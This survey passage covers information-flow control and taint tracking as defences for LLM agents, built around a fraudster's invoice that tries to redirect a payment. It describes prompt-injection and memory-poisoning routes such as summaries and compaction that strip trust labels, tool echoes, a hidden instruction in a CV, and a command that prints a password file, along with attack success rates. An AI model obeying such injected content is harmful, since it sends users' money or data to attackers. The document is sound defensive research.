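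Often the model reads the e-mail and picks the next tool itself, without an explicit `if`. In FIDES, the context label on the choice of tool then serves the same purpose as the program-counter label. Fenton's machine can restore the old label when a branch ends, because both paths continue from the same line. But a conversation has no such point, so the context label can only rise.

FIDES therefore protects the choice of tool from untrusted text, but its protection of secrets is weaker. Costa and colleagues guarantee only explicit secrecy, which means that replaying the exact steps of one run on data with different secrets must produce the same public data. This definition does not cover cases where different secrets would have led the agent to take different steps, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the secrets it has read.

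Costa and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any tool that can write public data once the agent has called a tool that can read secrets. TaintDroid and many other systems make the same compromise.

Garby and colleagues disagree. They say explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and an agent that writes and runs code can easily turn one into the other. They found Fenton's problem in CaMeL, which does keep a program-counter label. If a program sends an e-mail inside a branch that depends on a secret account balance, CaMeL blocks it. But if the branch changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the assignment runs. When it doesn't run, the label stays the same, and the program can send the e-mail in a later branch that tests the variable.

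This flaw has had little visible effect so far, because an attacker would struggle to get a model that plans in advance to write this pattern. But it rules out a general proof that CaMeL's labels are correct.

### Conversation rules in LLMbda

In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' own language, four commands use the conversation and its label, ℓ(C):

| Command | Required first | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
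| `send` | pc ⊑ ℓ(C) | Adds a message and joins the message's label to ℓ(C) |
| `recv` | pc ⊑ ℓ(C) | Gets the model's reply and runs it as code, with pc set to ℓ(C) |
| `fork` | nothing | Runs an expression in a copy of the conversation, then returns to the original |
| `clear` | pc ⊑ ℓ(C) | Empties the conversation and sets ℓ(C) to pc |

The requirement pc ⊑ ℓ(C) is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. A program may send an untrusted message to a trusted conversation, because the conversation's label rises whatever the message contains. But it may not use untrusted data to decide *whether* to send something to a trusted conversation. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false and then, if a secret is true, tells it that x is true. If LLMbda only raised the label when the second message was sent, the conversation would stay public whenever the secret was false, and the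 model's answer about x would reveal the secret. LLMbda instead stops the program when it attempts the second `send`.

The rule for `recv` means that LLMbda doesn't have to trust the code a model writes. Whatever the code does, its results are at least as restricted as the conversation that produced it.

After a `fork`, the main conversation keeps its old label, much as Fenton's machine returns to its old label at the end of a branch. This partly answers Costa and colleagues' objection. After a fork has read a secret, the program can still use public tools, provided that the secret doesn't influence whether or how it uses them. But the overdue invoice remains a problem, because the decision to pay is supposed to depend on the e-mail. No tracking rule can allow that unless an authorised step lowers the label.

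### A noninterference theorem for random replies

The usual test for noninterference compares two runs, but a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each result that an observer of trusted data could see. These probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. A run that LLMbda stops for breaking a rule also counts as unfinished.

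Their theorem says that if two starting points differ only in untrusted data, the two sets of probabilities are *compatible*. This means that some third set, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large for every result. To check this, one can take the larger probability for each result and add them up. Suppose the Northfield assistant produces one of two trusted results:

| Trusted result | Genuine invoice | Fraudster's invoice | Larger of the two |
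| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay the account on record | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ask a person | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 1, so the probabilities are compatible. If the unfinished runs had finished in the right way, the two columns would have been identical. If the genuine invoice had led to payment with probability 0.7 and to a question with probability 0.2, the last column would have added up to 1.1. Unfinished runs could not explain that difference, so the theorem rules out those probabilities.

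Comparing only the runs that finish, as Garby and colleagues first tried, doesn't work. Suppose a program outputs yes or no at random, and untrusted data can make it hang whenever it picks yes. Every finished run then outputs no. These runs look very different from the finished runs of the undisturbed program, although the untrusted data only stopped some runs from finishing.

The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see and returns an empty value. The skipping interpreter gives the same probabilities for both starting points, because it never uses the data that differs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter, since it can't get stuck in the parts it skips. Its probabilities therefore serve as the third set that the definition requires. Lean, a program that checks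 proofs, has verified the whole argument. The theorem covers every LLMbda program that doesn't deliberately lower a label, including programs that run code written by the model.

### What "termination-insensitive" leaves out

The theorem is termination-insensitive, so it allows untrusted data to influence whether a program finishes. A hostile e-mail could prevent the payment to Northfield, but it couldn't change the account in a payment that carries a trusted label. The same exception means that an observer may learn something about secret data from seeing a run stop. More generally, a monitor's decision to allow or deny an action can reveal information about the data it checked.

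Under this exception, the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured as half the sum of the differences for each result, can be at most the average probability of not finishing. Both figures are 0.1 in the table. If both programs always finish, the probabilities must be identical.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long a run takes. Denning and Denning had already excluded running time, power consumption and noise from their check. Garby and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They model all tools and data sources as part of the program, so someone still has to connect the real ones.

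### The cost of tracking decisions

Tracking every decision can taint almost everything. Hough and Bell (2022), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-flow Relationships*, cite an earlier tool for finding the inputs that make a program fail. When the tool tracked decisions, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. Loops are a major cause because labels can accumulate with each pass. If a program reads and tests a text character by character, the last character of the output can carry the labels of all the characters before it.

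However, a tracker that ignores decisions misses real connections. Web software encodes the character @ as `%40`. The software computes the digits 4 and 0 from the character, but the percent sign is a constant that it adds after testing the character. The tracker therefore links the @ to the two digits but not to the percent sign.

Hough and Bell measured both kinds of error with 48 tests on Java code that encodes or decodes text. They gave every input character its own label and compared the labels on the output with the correct ones, which are known because each piece of output represents a particular piece of input. Their method, Conflux, follows only tests for equality, ends each decision's influence sooner than the standard rule does, and uses a heuristic to stop labels accumulating in loops. The table includes ties for the best score, and the score accounts for both missing and false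 labels.

| Method | Tests with false labels | Tests with the best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore decisions | 0 | 23 |
| Follow every decision | 45 | 3 |
| Follow only tests for equality | 28 | 21 |
| Conflux | 2 | 43 |

Tracking taint through every decision never missed a connection, but it often linked every input to every output. Its score fell towards zero in 45 of the 48 tests as Hough and Bell increased the input from 8 to 1,024 characters or other units. Conflux's score stayed constant in all but two tests.

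These figures overstate the problem in some ways, because text encoders consist largely of loops and character tests, while an agent's plan may have only a few steps. But a plan that loops over an untrusted inbox has a similar problem, because every step inside the loop runs under an untrusted program-counter label, even a step that uses only constants.

Conflux can't simply replace the full rule in a security system. It misses some connections, and Hough and Bell exclude programs designed to evade tracking. These limits are reasonable for debugging, where a missed connection wastes some of a programmer's time, but an attacker could look for the decisions that the heuristic ignores.

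## How summaries, memory and tools lose labels

A tracker can compute every join correctly and still lose a label if the next step keeps only the text. Summarisers, memory stores and tools usually take text in and give text out, so an untrusted account number can pass through one of them unchanged while its label disappears. If the next component labels the number according to the component that passed it on, often the assistant, the number is treated as trusted although nobody has approved it.

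### The account number from Monday to Thursday

Suppose the employee asks the assistant on Monday to go through the week's invoices, and the fraudster's is among them. The assistant summarises them and saves a note: "Northfield Paper now uses the account ending 0417." On Thursday, in a new session, the employee asks the assistant to pay Northfield. The assistant finds the note and copies the account number into the payment call.

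| Step | Where the label belongs | How a system can drop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the e-mail | On the mail tool's result | The tool returns text without a label |
| Writing the summary | On the summary, as the join of everything the model had read | The summariser returns only text |
| Saving the note | In a field of the memory record that the model can't edit | The store has no such field, or labels the note by its author, the assistant |
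| Opening the note on Thursday | On the new session's context | The application inserts the note as the user's own history |
| Paying | In the check on the account number | The check finds a trusted label and allows the payment |

Losing a label once is enough to defeat the protection, because each later step can only join the labels it receives. If the note arrives on Thursday marked as trusted, the payment will go through even if every later step tracks labels perfectly.

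### Memory consolidation

Many assistants store short memories rather than whole conversations. A language model condenses each conversation into these memories, a step called consolidation. Xu and colleagues tested how consolidation affects the recorded source of a claim, using the same two-part pattern as the Northfield case. In Task A, the agent reads something from outside and writes a memory. In Task B, it retrieves the memory and may act on it. In one of their examples, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up a monitor, and the consolidated memory describes this as the user's workflow.

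Xu and colleagues count a memory as laundered if it presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Six open-weight models wrote memories for attack scenarios based on AgentDojo, and each laundered between 95.8% and 100% of them. Counting only successful attacks would have missed most of the laundering. With Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, 8 of 96 attacks led to the unauthorised action, but 95 of the 96 memories had lost their source. Those memories stay in the store, where a later request may trigger them.

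Their non-amplification rule applies to each claim in a memory separately. If a memory m contains a claim q, and observations o₁ to oₙ support q, then

auth(q, m) ⪯ min(auth(o₁), …, auth(oₙ)),

where auth is a level of authority and higher means more trusted. A note that combines Northfield's name from the company record with the account number from the e-mail can therefore keep a high level for the name and a low one for the number. The only exception is a confirmation that the platform has recorded for the same user, target and kind of action.

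Xu and colleagues built this rule into a memory firewall. Each memory record has a text field, which the model writes, and fields for source and trust, which only the platform can write. Before a tool call, ordinary code looks for the memories that support the call's arguments by matching identifiers such as accounts and web addresses. If the match is unclear, the code uses the lowest trust level among all the retrieved memories. A search may rely on outside content, but a payment needs support that the user has confirmed.

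In hand-built scenarios with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defence. A filter that looked for typical injection phrases stopped none of those 28, because consolidation had already removed them. The firewall stopped all 30 attacks and allowed all 12 legitimate actions.

Any gate that reads the record correctly could get that perfect score, because the legitimate cases came with a recorded confirmation and the attacks did not. The tests with damaged records are more informative. When a fifth of the provenance was missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. When the researchers forged a tenth of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

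### Tags that the model only reads

A simpler approach is to write the source into the memory, for example "from an e-mail, unverified", and rely on the model to use it cautiously. Xu and colleagues tried this without the gate. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories for the hand-built scenarios, 96.7% of attacks succeeded with the source included, compared with 86.7% for ordinary memories.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined how models treat such tags. In the main experiment, an agent grants or denies access based on what it remembers about each person's clearance. For example, Alice is only a viewer, but a user has remarked that she was promoted to admin. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, always rewrote such remarks as statements of fact, unlike a store that kept the original wording. With mem0's version in memory, each of five models wrongly granted 72% of the requests. Tagging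 the memory as unverified lowered this to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model.

A stronger instruction, not to trust the memory at all, stopped the wrong decisions in the access tests. But the agents then ignored the memory altogether and referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

Kwon also varied the wording of the false claim. A flat statement led to wrong grants 81% of the time on every model, and so did one that falsely cited a "system of record". Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference on only one model. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. The models responded mainly to how confident the sentence sounded, which an attacker can choose.

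These are small, constructed scenarios, with ten stored claims and five requests each in the mem0 test, so the exact rates may not carry over to real products. The underlying problem doesn't depend on those rates. A tag in the context is only one piece of the text that affects the model's output, whereas a label check runs in code outside the model, so the model's reasoning can't change the result. Showing labels to a model can still help, as it did with PRUDENTIA's planning, but there FIDES's code also checked every call.

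Labels would not have prevented all the harm Kwon found. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but lost the role in a session that never reached the memory product. Agents using the outdated memory wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The original remark was true and could have come from a trusted person, so a correct integrity label would not have blocked it.

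### Three laundering routes

Consolidation is one of three routes that Louck describes in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. In the Northfield case, they would look like this:

- **Self-summary:** the assistant rewrites the e-mail as its own note, and the system trusts the note because the assistant wrote it.
- **Trusted-tool echo:** the company's document search returns the text of the e-mail, and the system trusts the result because it trusts the search tool.
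- **Repeated claims:** the fraudster sends the same account number in several e-mails, and the system takes their agreement as confirmation.

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can use these routes to raise an item's authority without real consent from a trusted party. A non-malleable defence guarantees D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x), where D(x) is the authority the defence gives to item x, τ is any sequence of the three transformations, and ⊑ again ranks trusted above untrusted. This is the anti-laundering invariant applied to those three transformations.

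Three theorems compare the options in a small formal model of writing, retrieving and acting on memories. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and a program checks every state the model can reach.

1. A defence that decides from an item's content, or from a derivation link that rewording can break, is unsound. The program finds a violation in three steps: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
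2. Without an origin label set at the moment of writing, a violation is also reachable.
3. A gate that uses origin labels is safe in all 3,270 reachable states. It lets an untrusted value through only after two independent trusted sources have backed it or the user has approved that particular action.

(The first theorem doesn't apply to a gate that refuses every action, but such a gate is useless.) To go beyond this model size, Louck had the program check that a stronger condition holds at the start and that every possible single step preserves it. A written argument, not checked by machine, then explains why the number of slots and sessions doesn't matter.

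Louck's benchmark compares five kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The legitimate actions in the table are those that trusted sources had backed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% |
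| Information-flow control that trusts memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin labels set at writing | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Content scoring caught the attacks in their original form but none of the extra harm caused by rewording them. Louck also tried stricter settings for a model that scored each memory for malice. The only setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that blocked no legitimate action, about 26% of the attacks succeeded.

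Derivation links worked against repeated claims but not against self-summaries or tool echoes. The tested version, modelled on a system called MemLineage, treats a memory as trusted when it can't establish where the memory came from. Louck reversed this default on three models. The success rate of self-summary attacks then fell from 78% to zero, but tool echoes still worked 74% of the time because the link to the trusted tool was genuine. The stricter default also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

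### PerMIT's objection

The fourth row of the table is a baseline that represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES. In *PerMIT*, a design for an assistant's long-term memory, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that this baseline treats everything it retrieves from memory as trusted. Its failures therefore don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail.

Louck's appendix supports the objection, since it describes the baseline as assuming that the memory store is clean. On that assumption, the system has no taint to check, and its scores in the table match those of the undefended agent exactly. If the memory store had kept the e-mail's label with Monday's note, FIDES would have received an untrusted account number on Thursday. The baseline does show what happens if someone attaches an ordinary memory product to such a system and forgets the labels. Xu and colleagues didn't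 test CaMeL or FIDES with their memories either, so neither study settles how well the real systems would do.

### Context compaction

An assistant can also lose labels within a single session, through compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the application asks a model to summarise the earlier messages and continues from the summary.

Each message in a conversation has a role, such as user or tool, which serves as a rough integrity label. Some defences depend on this label. Progent, for example, has a model read the user's request and write a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments, then enforces that policy in code. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, examined what such a defence reads after compaction. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and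 OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the agent inserted the summary as a user message. The summary mixes the user's words with text from tools and documents, and the user role gives all of it the user's authority.

Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because a policy fixed at the first request let the agent complete few later tasks. To isolate the effect of the role, they supplied the same summaries as user messages and as tool results. In their banking tests, the policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was a user message and in none of 28 when it was a tool result. Dabirsiaghi (2026) similarly found in *Compaction Laundering* that losses across nine coding agents depended on whether speaker roles stayed typed or became plain text.

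Better summarising models solve only part of the problem. When the attacker's account came with an injected instruction, two recent OpenAI models flagged the account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. When it appeared as ordinary data, they mostly left it unmarked. In one test, which resembled the Northfield case, the user first asked what a document said and, after compaction, asked the agent to do what the document required. The policy then contained the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases. When Progent read only the user's two messages, the policy never contained either.

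Even stating the right account in advance didn't protect the user. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that listed a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy based on the summary permitted payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote the policy, the share was 59%. A policy based on the user's own words never permitted that payment.

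Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any defence that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the defence permits an action based on a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it permits one based on an attacker's imitation. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the defence might read in the two cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the defence accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. The distance can be large for an injected instruction, which looks unlike a normal invoice, but a false account number in the usual format may leave it at zero, and then improving the summarising model cannot help. Louck's first theorem shows that laundering can defeat a defence based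 on content, and this bound limits how far such a defence's acceptance rates for genuine and forged notices can differ.

The fix is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer gets only the user's own messages, copied word for word. When each message arrives, the application attaches a code computed with a secret key that the agent can't read. Before writing a policy, the application checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing.

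Fei and colleagues compared the versions on 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. Without the repair, seven attacks succeeded after compaction and the agent completed nine of the users' tasks. With the repair and the summary presented as a tool result, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. It completed 27 without compaction, so summarising reduced the number of completed tasks even when the labels survived.

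CaMeL was less vulnerable from the start because it attaches labels to values instead of relying on the request. In the banking tests, it carried out the attacker's action in 3 of 36 episodes after compaction.

The repair protects only what the user has said. In the Northfield case, the employee never states an account number, so the system can't tell from their messages which account is right. The proven limit still applies to that choice unless the system can authenticate the document, for example by checking a signature from the real supplier.

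### Labels set by the channel

A label survives rewording if the model can't edit it and the system doesn't derive it from the wording. The memory designs of Louck and of Xu and colleagues both assign labels when a record is written, based on the channel the data arrived through. An e-mail containing the words "confirmed by finance" still gets the label for e-mail.

The labels can be stored outside the memory product. Louck ran the origin-label monitor with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The monitor kept its own record of where each item came from, so Mem0's rewriting couldn't alter the labels. Attacks succeeded in half of the 96 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. In both cases, 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through.

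A note that the assistant writes itself arrives on the assistant's own channel, but its contents may come from anywhere, so the channel alone isn't enough to determine its label. Louck's design gives the note the label of whatever untrusted item it derives from, which requires knowing the source. Louck acknowledges that if a model pieces together a dangerous value from several fragments in its context, the monitor may not detect the connection.

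### Writing inherits everything read

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, avoid that question with a coarser rule. Any location the agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent read before the write:

ℓ(location) := ℓ(r₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are all the items read so far. This is the context label carried over into storage. Monday's note becomes untrusted because the assistant had opened the fraudster's e-mail, and nobody has to work out which sentence came from where. The label is still there when Thursday's session reads the note. A note about the office's opening hours, written after the same e-mail, would be untrusted too.

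Kairos monitors files and network traffic from outside the agent, at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs. It has no access to the model's context. The agent can write a script, save an account number in a file or call another program, and each reaches Kairos as an ordinary read or write. The agent's output can't add to Kairos's list of trusted values. Otherwise, the agent could make an untrusted number trusted by saving it and reading it back.

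For payments and other outgoing actions, Kairos compares individual values. An account number counts as trusted only if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitals and spaces. This is more permissive than a context label, since the assistant could still pay the account in the company record after reading the e-mail. But matching doesn't show why the agent chose a value or distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one. Matching also fails if the agent deliberately disguises a secret before sending it, so Hempel and colleagues exclude such agents from this part of their claims.

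When a value doesn't match, Kairos holds the action back where it can and lets a person or another model decide. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, this lowered the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when nobody was attacking, about the same as without a defence. When Kairos instead refused every action it couldn't match, the agent completed only 42.7%, so about half of the completed tasks depended on holding actions back for a second model to judge. AgentDojo's tasks don't continue from one session to the next, so these results provide little evidence about the rule for stored notes.

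### Tool outputs inherit their inputs

Trusting a tool means trusting that it is the real tool and does its job, not trusting the data that passes through it. Xu and colleagues therefore give a tool's output the lowest trust level among the tool and all the data it received. If the company's own invoice reader extracts an account number from the fraudster's e-mail, the number is as untrusted as the e-mail, even if the invoice reader worked perfectly.

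Louck applies the same rule without looking inside the tool. The monitor joins the labels of the arguments and retrieved memories that go into the call and attaches the result to the output. The output is trusted only if all the inputs are trusted and the tool is on a list of authoritative sources. This is enough for tools that transform their arguments. But a search tool can return untrusted text from an outsider's document even when the query is trusted, so either the tool must supply a label for each document or the system must leave the tool off the list.

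PerMIT goes furthest and treats all tool outputs as untrusted, including error messages. Even an account number from the company's supplier database would need approval before the first payment. Untrusted text reaches the main agent only as an opaque handle, much like a hidden variable in FIDES. A quarantined model can read and summarise the text, but the summary is untrusted when it goes back into memory. Approving a value creates a new trusted copy and doesn't change the original's label.

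Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the proofs in Lean for the single-user case. First, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or text the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Second, if two runs differ only in untrusted content, and everything displayed for approval and every decision is the same in both, the agent behaves the same in both. Hidden memories can therefore influence the agent only through the approval screen, though the proofs don't guarantee that the user's approvals are wise.

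On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack lies dormant in memory until a later session, no attacks succeeded against PerMIT with any of four models, even though the assistant's own model made the approval decisions. With Kimi-K2.5, PerMIT scored 91% on usefulness, while an ordinary memory that retrieves relevant past text scored 68% and let 80% of attacks succeed. With GPT-5.4, PerMIT scored 83%, while the ordinary memory scored 99% but let 20% of attacks succeed. Hiding the text seems to provide much of the protection, because even a version of PerMIT that approved everything let at most 10% of attacks succeed.

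### Messages between agents

Suppose the company splits the work between two agents, one that reads invoices and one that makes payments. The first sends the second a message: "Northfield's details are up to date, account ending 0417." If the message is plain text, the payment agent can't tell that the number came from an e-mail. The message may even appear to come from the user. In the 78 transcripts of Claude Code's sub-agents that Fei and colleagues collected, the parent agent wrote the sub-agent's first instructions, and they arrived in the user role.

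*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* gives an example of semantic laundering involving secrecy. A development team's log mentions a bug fix in the login system of "Project Titan", a confidential project. One agent rewords this as a fix in a flagship project, and another shortens it to "Improved login security". A system that searches for the project's name won't flag the final version, so a marketing agent might send it to customers.

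The proposed repair attaches to each message a signed token listing the restrictions on its sources. A message based on several others gets all of their restrictions. Rewording can't remove a restriction, because it doesn't change the sources. The drawback is that a summary keeps its restrictions even if nothing confidential is left in it. On a benchmark of 200 scenarios, the full system scored 0.95 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Without tokens passing between agents, the score fell to 0.53.

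*SafeFlow* carries labels along every delegation, message and tool call. An agent can't remove a label by explaining why something is safe. *SafeFlow* also holds irreversible actions until it has checked the whole chain of steps behind them. The payment agent's transfer would wait while the system traced the account number back through the message to the e-mail.

On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. The remaining successes are unsurprising, since a language model assigns many of the initial labels by reading the request, and the rules can act only on the labels they receive. When the researchers disguised the requests with four known jailbreak techniques, between 19% and 32% of attacks succeeded.

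## The spread of taint and attempts to limit it by measuring influence

When a system keeps labels through every summary, note and message, almost everything soon ends up tainted. The join never lowers a label, so one untrusted page can make every later action in the same context need approval. Security researchers call this label creep. Several groups have tried to limit it by checking whether untrusted text affected the output, instead of whether it was in the context.

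### A ten-step run

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay what the company owes Northfield, book a room, reorder paper, summarise Northfield's latest e-mail and copy the new phone number from that e-mail into the supplier record. The table shows the run twice. It gives the label of the result for steps that fetch or produce text, and shows whether someone has to approve each consequential action.

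| Step | One label for the whole context | A label for each value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read Northfield's supplier record | trusted | trusted |
| 2. Read Northfield's e-mail | untrusted | untrusted |
| 3. Pay €4,200 into the account on record | needs approval | allowed |
| 4. Read the office calendar | untrusted | trusted |
| 5. Book a room for the accounts meeting | needs approval | allowed |
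| 6. Read the stock list | untrusted | trusted |
| 7. Order paper from the approved catalogue | needs approval | allowed |
| 8. Extract the phone number from the e-mail | untrusted | untrusted |
| 9. Summarise the e-mail | untrusted | untrusted |
| 10. Put the phone number in the supplier record | needs approval | needs approval |

Only step 10 uses anything from the e-mail, but with a single label, all four actions need approval. Even the calendar data is labeled untrusted, because a call's result inherits the label of the context that the call was made from. Reading the e-mail at step 8 would have avoided three approvals, but only until the employee's next request.

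With a label for each value, one approval is enough, but only if the assistant planned all ten steps before it read the e-mail, so that the e-mail couldn't affect the choice of any of them. The tool policies also have to check each argument separately. Girrens and Wang's SPA checks all of a call's arguments together, so it would have rejected the payment at step 3 if the payment had quoted the e-mail's invoice number as a reference.

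Separate labels slow the spread of taint but don't stop it. Suppose the employee allows step 10 once, without marking the phone number as trusted. The supplier record now contains an untrusted field. If the database keeps one label per record, the whole record is untrusted, and next month even a payment to the account on record will need approval.

### Answering again without the untrusted text

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) proposes a way to get a less restricted label without breaking the rule. The model answers using everything in the context. The system then checks whether the less restricted documents alone would have supported nearly the same answer. If so, it discards the first answer, runs the model again on only those documents, and returns the new answer with their label.

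The system uses perplexity to decide what counts as nearly the same. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. Documents can be left out if this raises the perplexity of the original answer by no more than λ, a tolerance that the developer chooses. Suppose λ is 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, and the employee asks how much the company owes Northfield. With the record and the e-mail in the context, the model gives each token of "€4,200" a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With the record alone, the probability is 0.8 and the perplexity is 1.25. The increase of about 0.14 is within the tolerance, so the system answers again from the record alone, and the new answer is trusted.

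If the employee asks for the account number on the invoice, the record doesn't help. The probability might fall to 0.1 and the perplexity rise to 10, so the system keeps the first answer and its untrusted label.

The guarantee holds even if the perplexity test is wrong. If the test wrongly leaves out an important document, the new answer may be worse, but its label is still correct because the model never received the untrusted text. An attacker can influence only whether the employee gets a trusted answer. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add distracting documents until the system can no longer lower the label. This resembles the exception in LLMbda's theorem, which lets untrusted data stop a program but not change its trusted results.

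They tested the method with two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model:

- In 40 short conversations with an assistant that searches the web, e-mail or a calendar, the label could be lowered in 20. The method lowered it in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. In these 20 cases, the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals.
- In a set of questions about pairs of news articles, one reliable and one not, the label could be lowered for 647 of 3,465 questions. With the smaller model, the method got 57% of these right. In 23% of the cases where it lowered a label, it left out an article that the correct answer needed.
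- In a set where each of 14 documents had its own label, there were 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right ones for 86% of the questions. Asking the larger model which documents it had used worked for only 13%.

The main drawback is the extra model calls. With two labels, one comparison is enough, but with many unrelated labels the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of documents. If it is known in advance that the answer must be trusted, the system can skip the search and give the model only trusted documents.

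Most later proposals keep the original answer and change its label. Under the two-run test for noninterference, this is very different from regenerating the answer. Regenerating gives the same trusted answer whether the mailbox held the genuine invoice or the fraudster's, because neither reaches the second call. Relabelling keeps an answer that the model wrote after reading the invoice, and marks it as trusted because of an estimate that the invoice didn't matter.

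### Influence in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, estimates how strongly each part of a language model's input affects its output. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Suppose small random noise were added to the embeddings of one passage, such as the account number in an e-mail. The more the model's next token would reveal about that noise, the stronger the passage's influence, and if the token would reveal nothing, the influence is zero.

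The exact amount of information is too expensive to compute for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

GIF = ½ log₂(1 + v·s₁) + ½ log₂(1 + v·s₂) + …

Here v is the variance of the noise, and each s measures how strongly the output's probabilities respond to noise in one direction. If v·s is 3 in one direction and 0 in all the others, the score is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

In one example, an assistant screening job applicants obeys a hidden instruction in a CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

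Štorek and colleagues proved, and checked in Lean, that as the noise shrinks towards zero, the score doesn't underestimate the true flow, apart from an error that shrinks faster than the noise. The theorem covers only tiny changes to one particular text, so it doesn't apply to replacing the genuine invoice with the fraudster's, which may differ from it in every word.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out a related weakness. Scores of this kind approach zero when the model is nearly certain of its output. If the next token is "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, the sensitivity is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An e-mail may therefore get a low score because it has influenced the model so strongly that the output is nearly certain. Such near-certainty is common. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, less than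 1% of the probability went to other tokens.

GIF still did well at finding suspicious text. Štorek and colleagues tested how well it separated runs that broke a security policy from runs that didn't, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they looked at the 50 most influential tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo across six models, compared with 0.84 for RTBAS, which relies on the model's attention. On AgentDAM, a benchmark for privacy leaks, GIF averaged 0.75 and RTBAS 0.57. The researchers supplied the location of the attack or the private data, which a deployed system wouldn't know.

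In one AgentDojo test, an injected instruction told the agent to send the contents of an e-mail to an attacker's address. The agent sent a message to that address but with different contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF, however, traced 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injection.

The more practical version of GIF picks out one to three influential passages, and a second language model decides whether to allow the action. With three passages, the small Qwen 3 8B model did about as well on AgentDojo and another injection benchmark as GPT-5.5 did with the full record, at less than an eightieth of the cost. But the Lean proof doesn't apply to the second model's decision. A developer also can't simply pick a safe limit in bits, because the approximation ranks passages accurately but its absolute scores are less reliable.

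### Predicting which parts of a prompt matter

Many programs call a language model with a fixed template and fill in its placeholders when they run, for example with a customer's name and the text of an e-mail. Two tools predict which placeholders reach the output.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which compares the placeholder's text with the output and needs no access to the model's internals. Language models sort each pair into one of 25 categories, from exact copying through translation and summary to no visible trace. The taint stays unless the category means the content didn't reach the output. A product review that the model reduces to the score "4" still counts as reaching the output.

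In taint analysis, PRISM had an F1 score of 81.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative and 47.5% for tainting every output. PRISM also flagged all six known vulnerabilities tested in OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, and cleared all six repaired versions. One of the vulnerabilities could let an attacker's message make the assistant run a command that printed the computer's password file.

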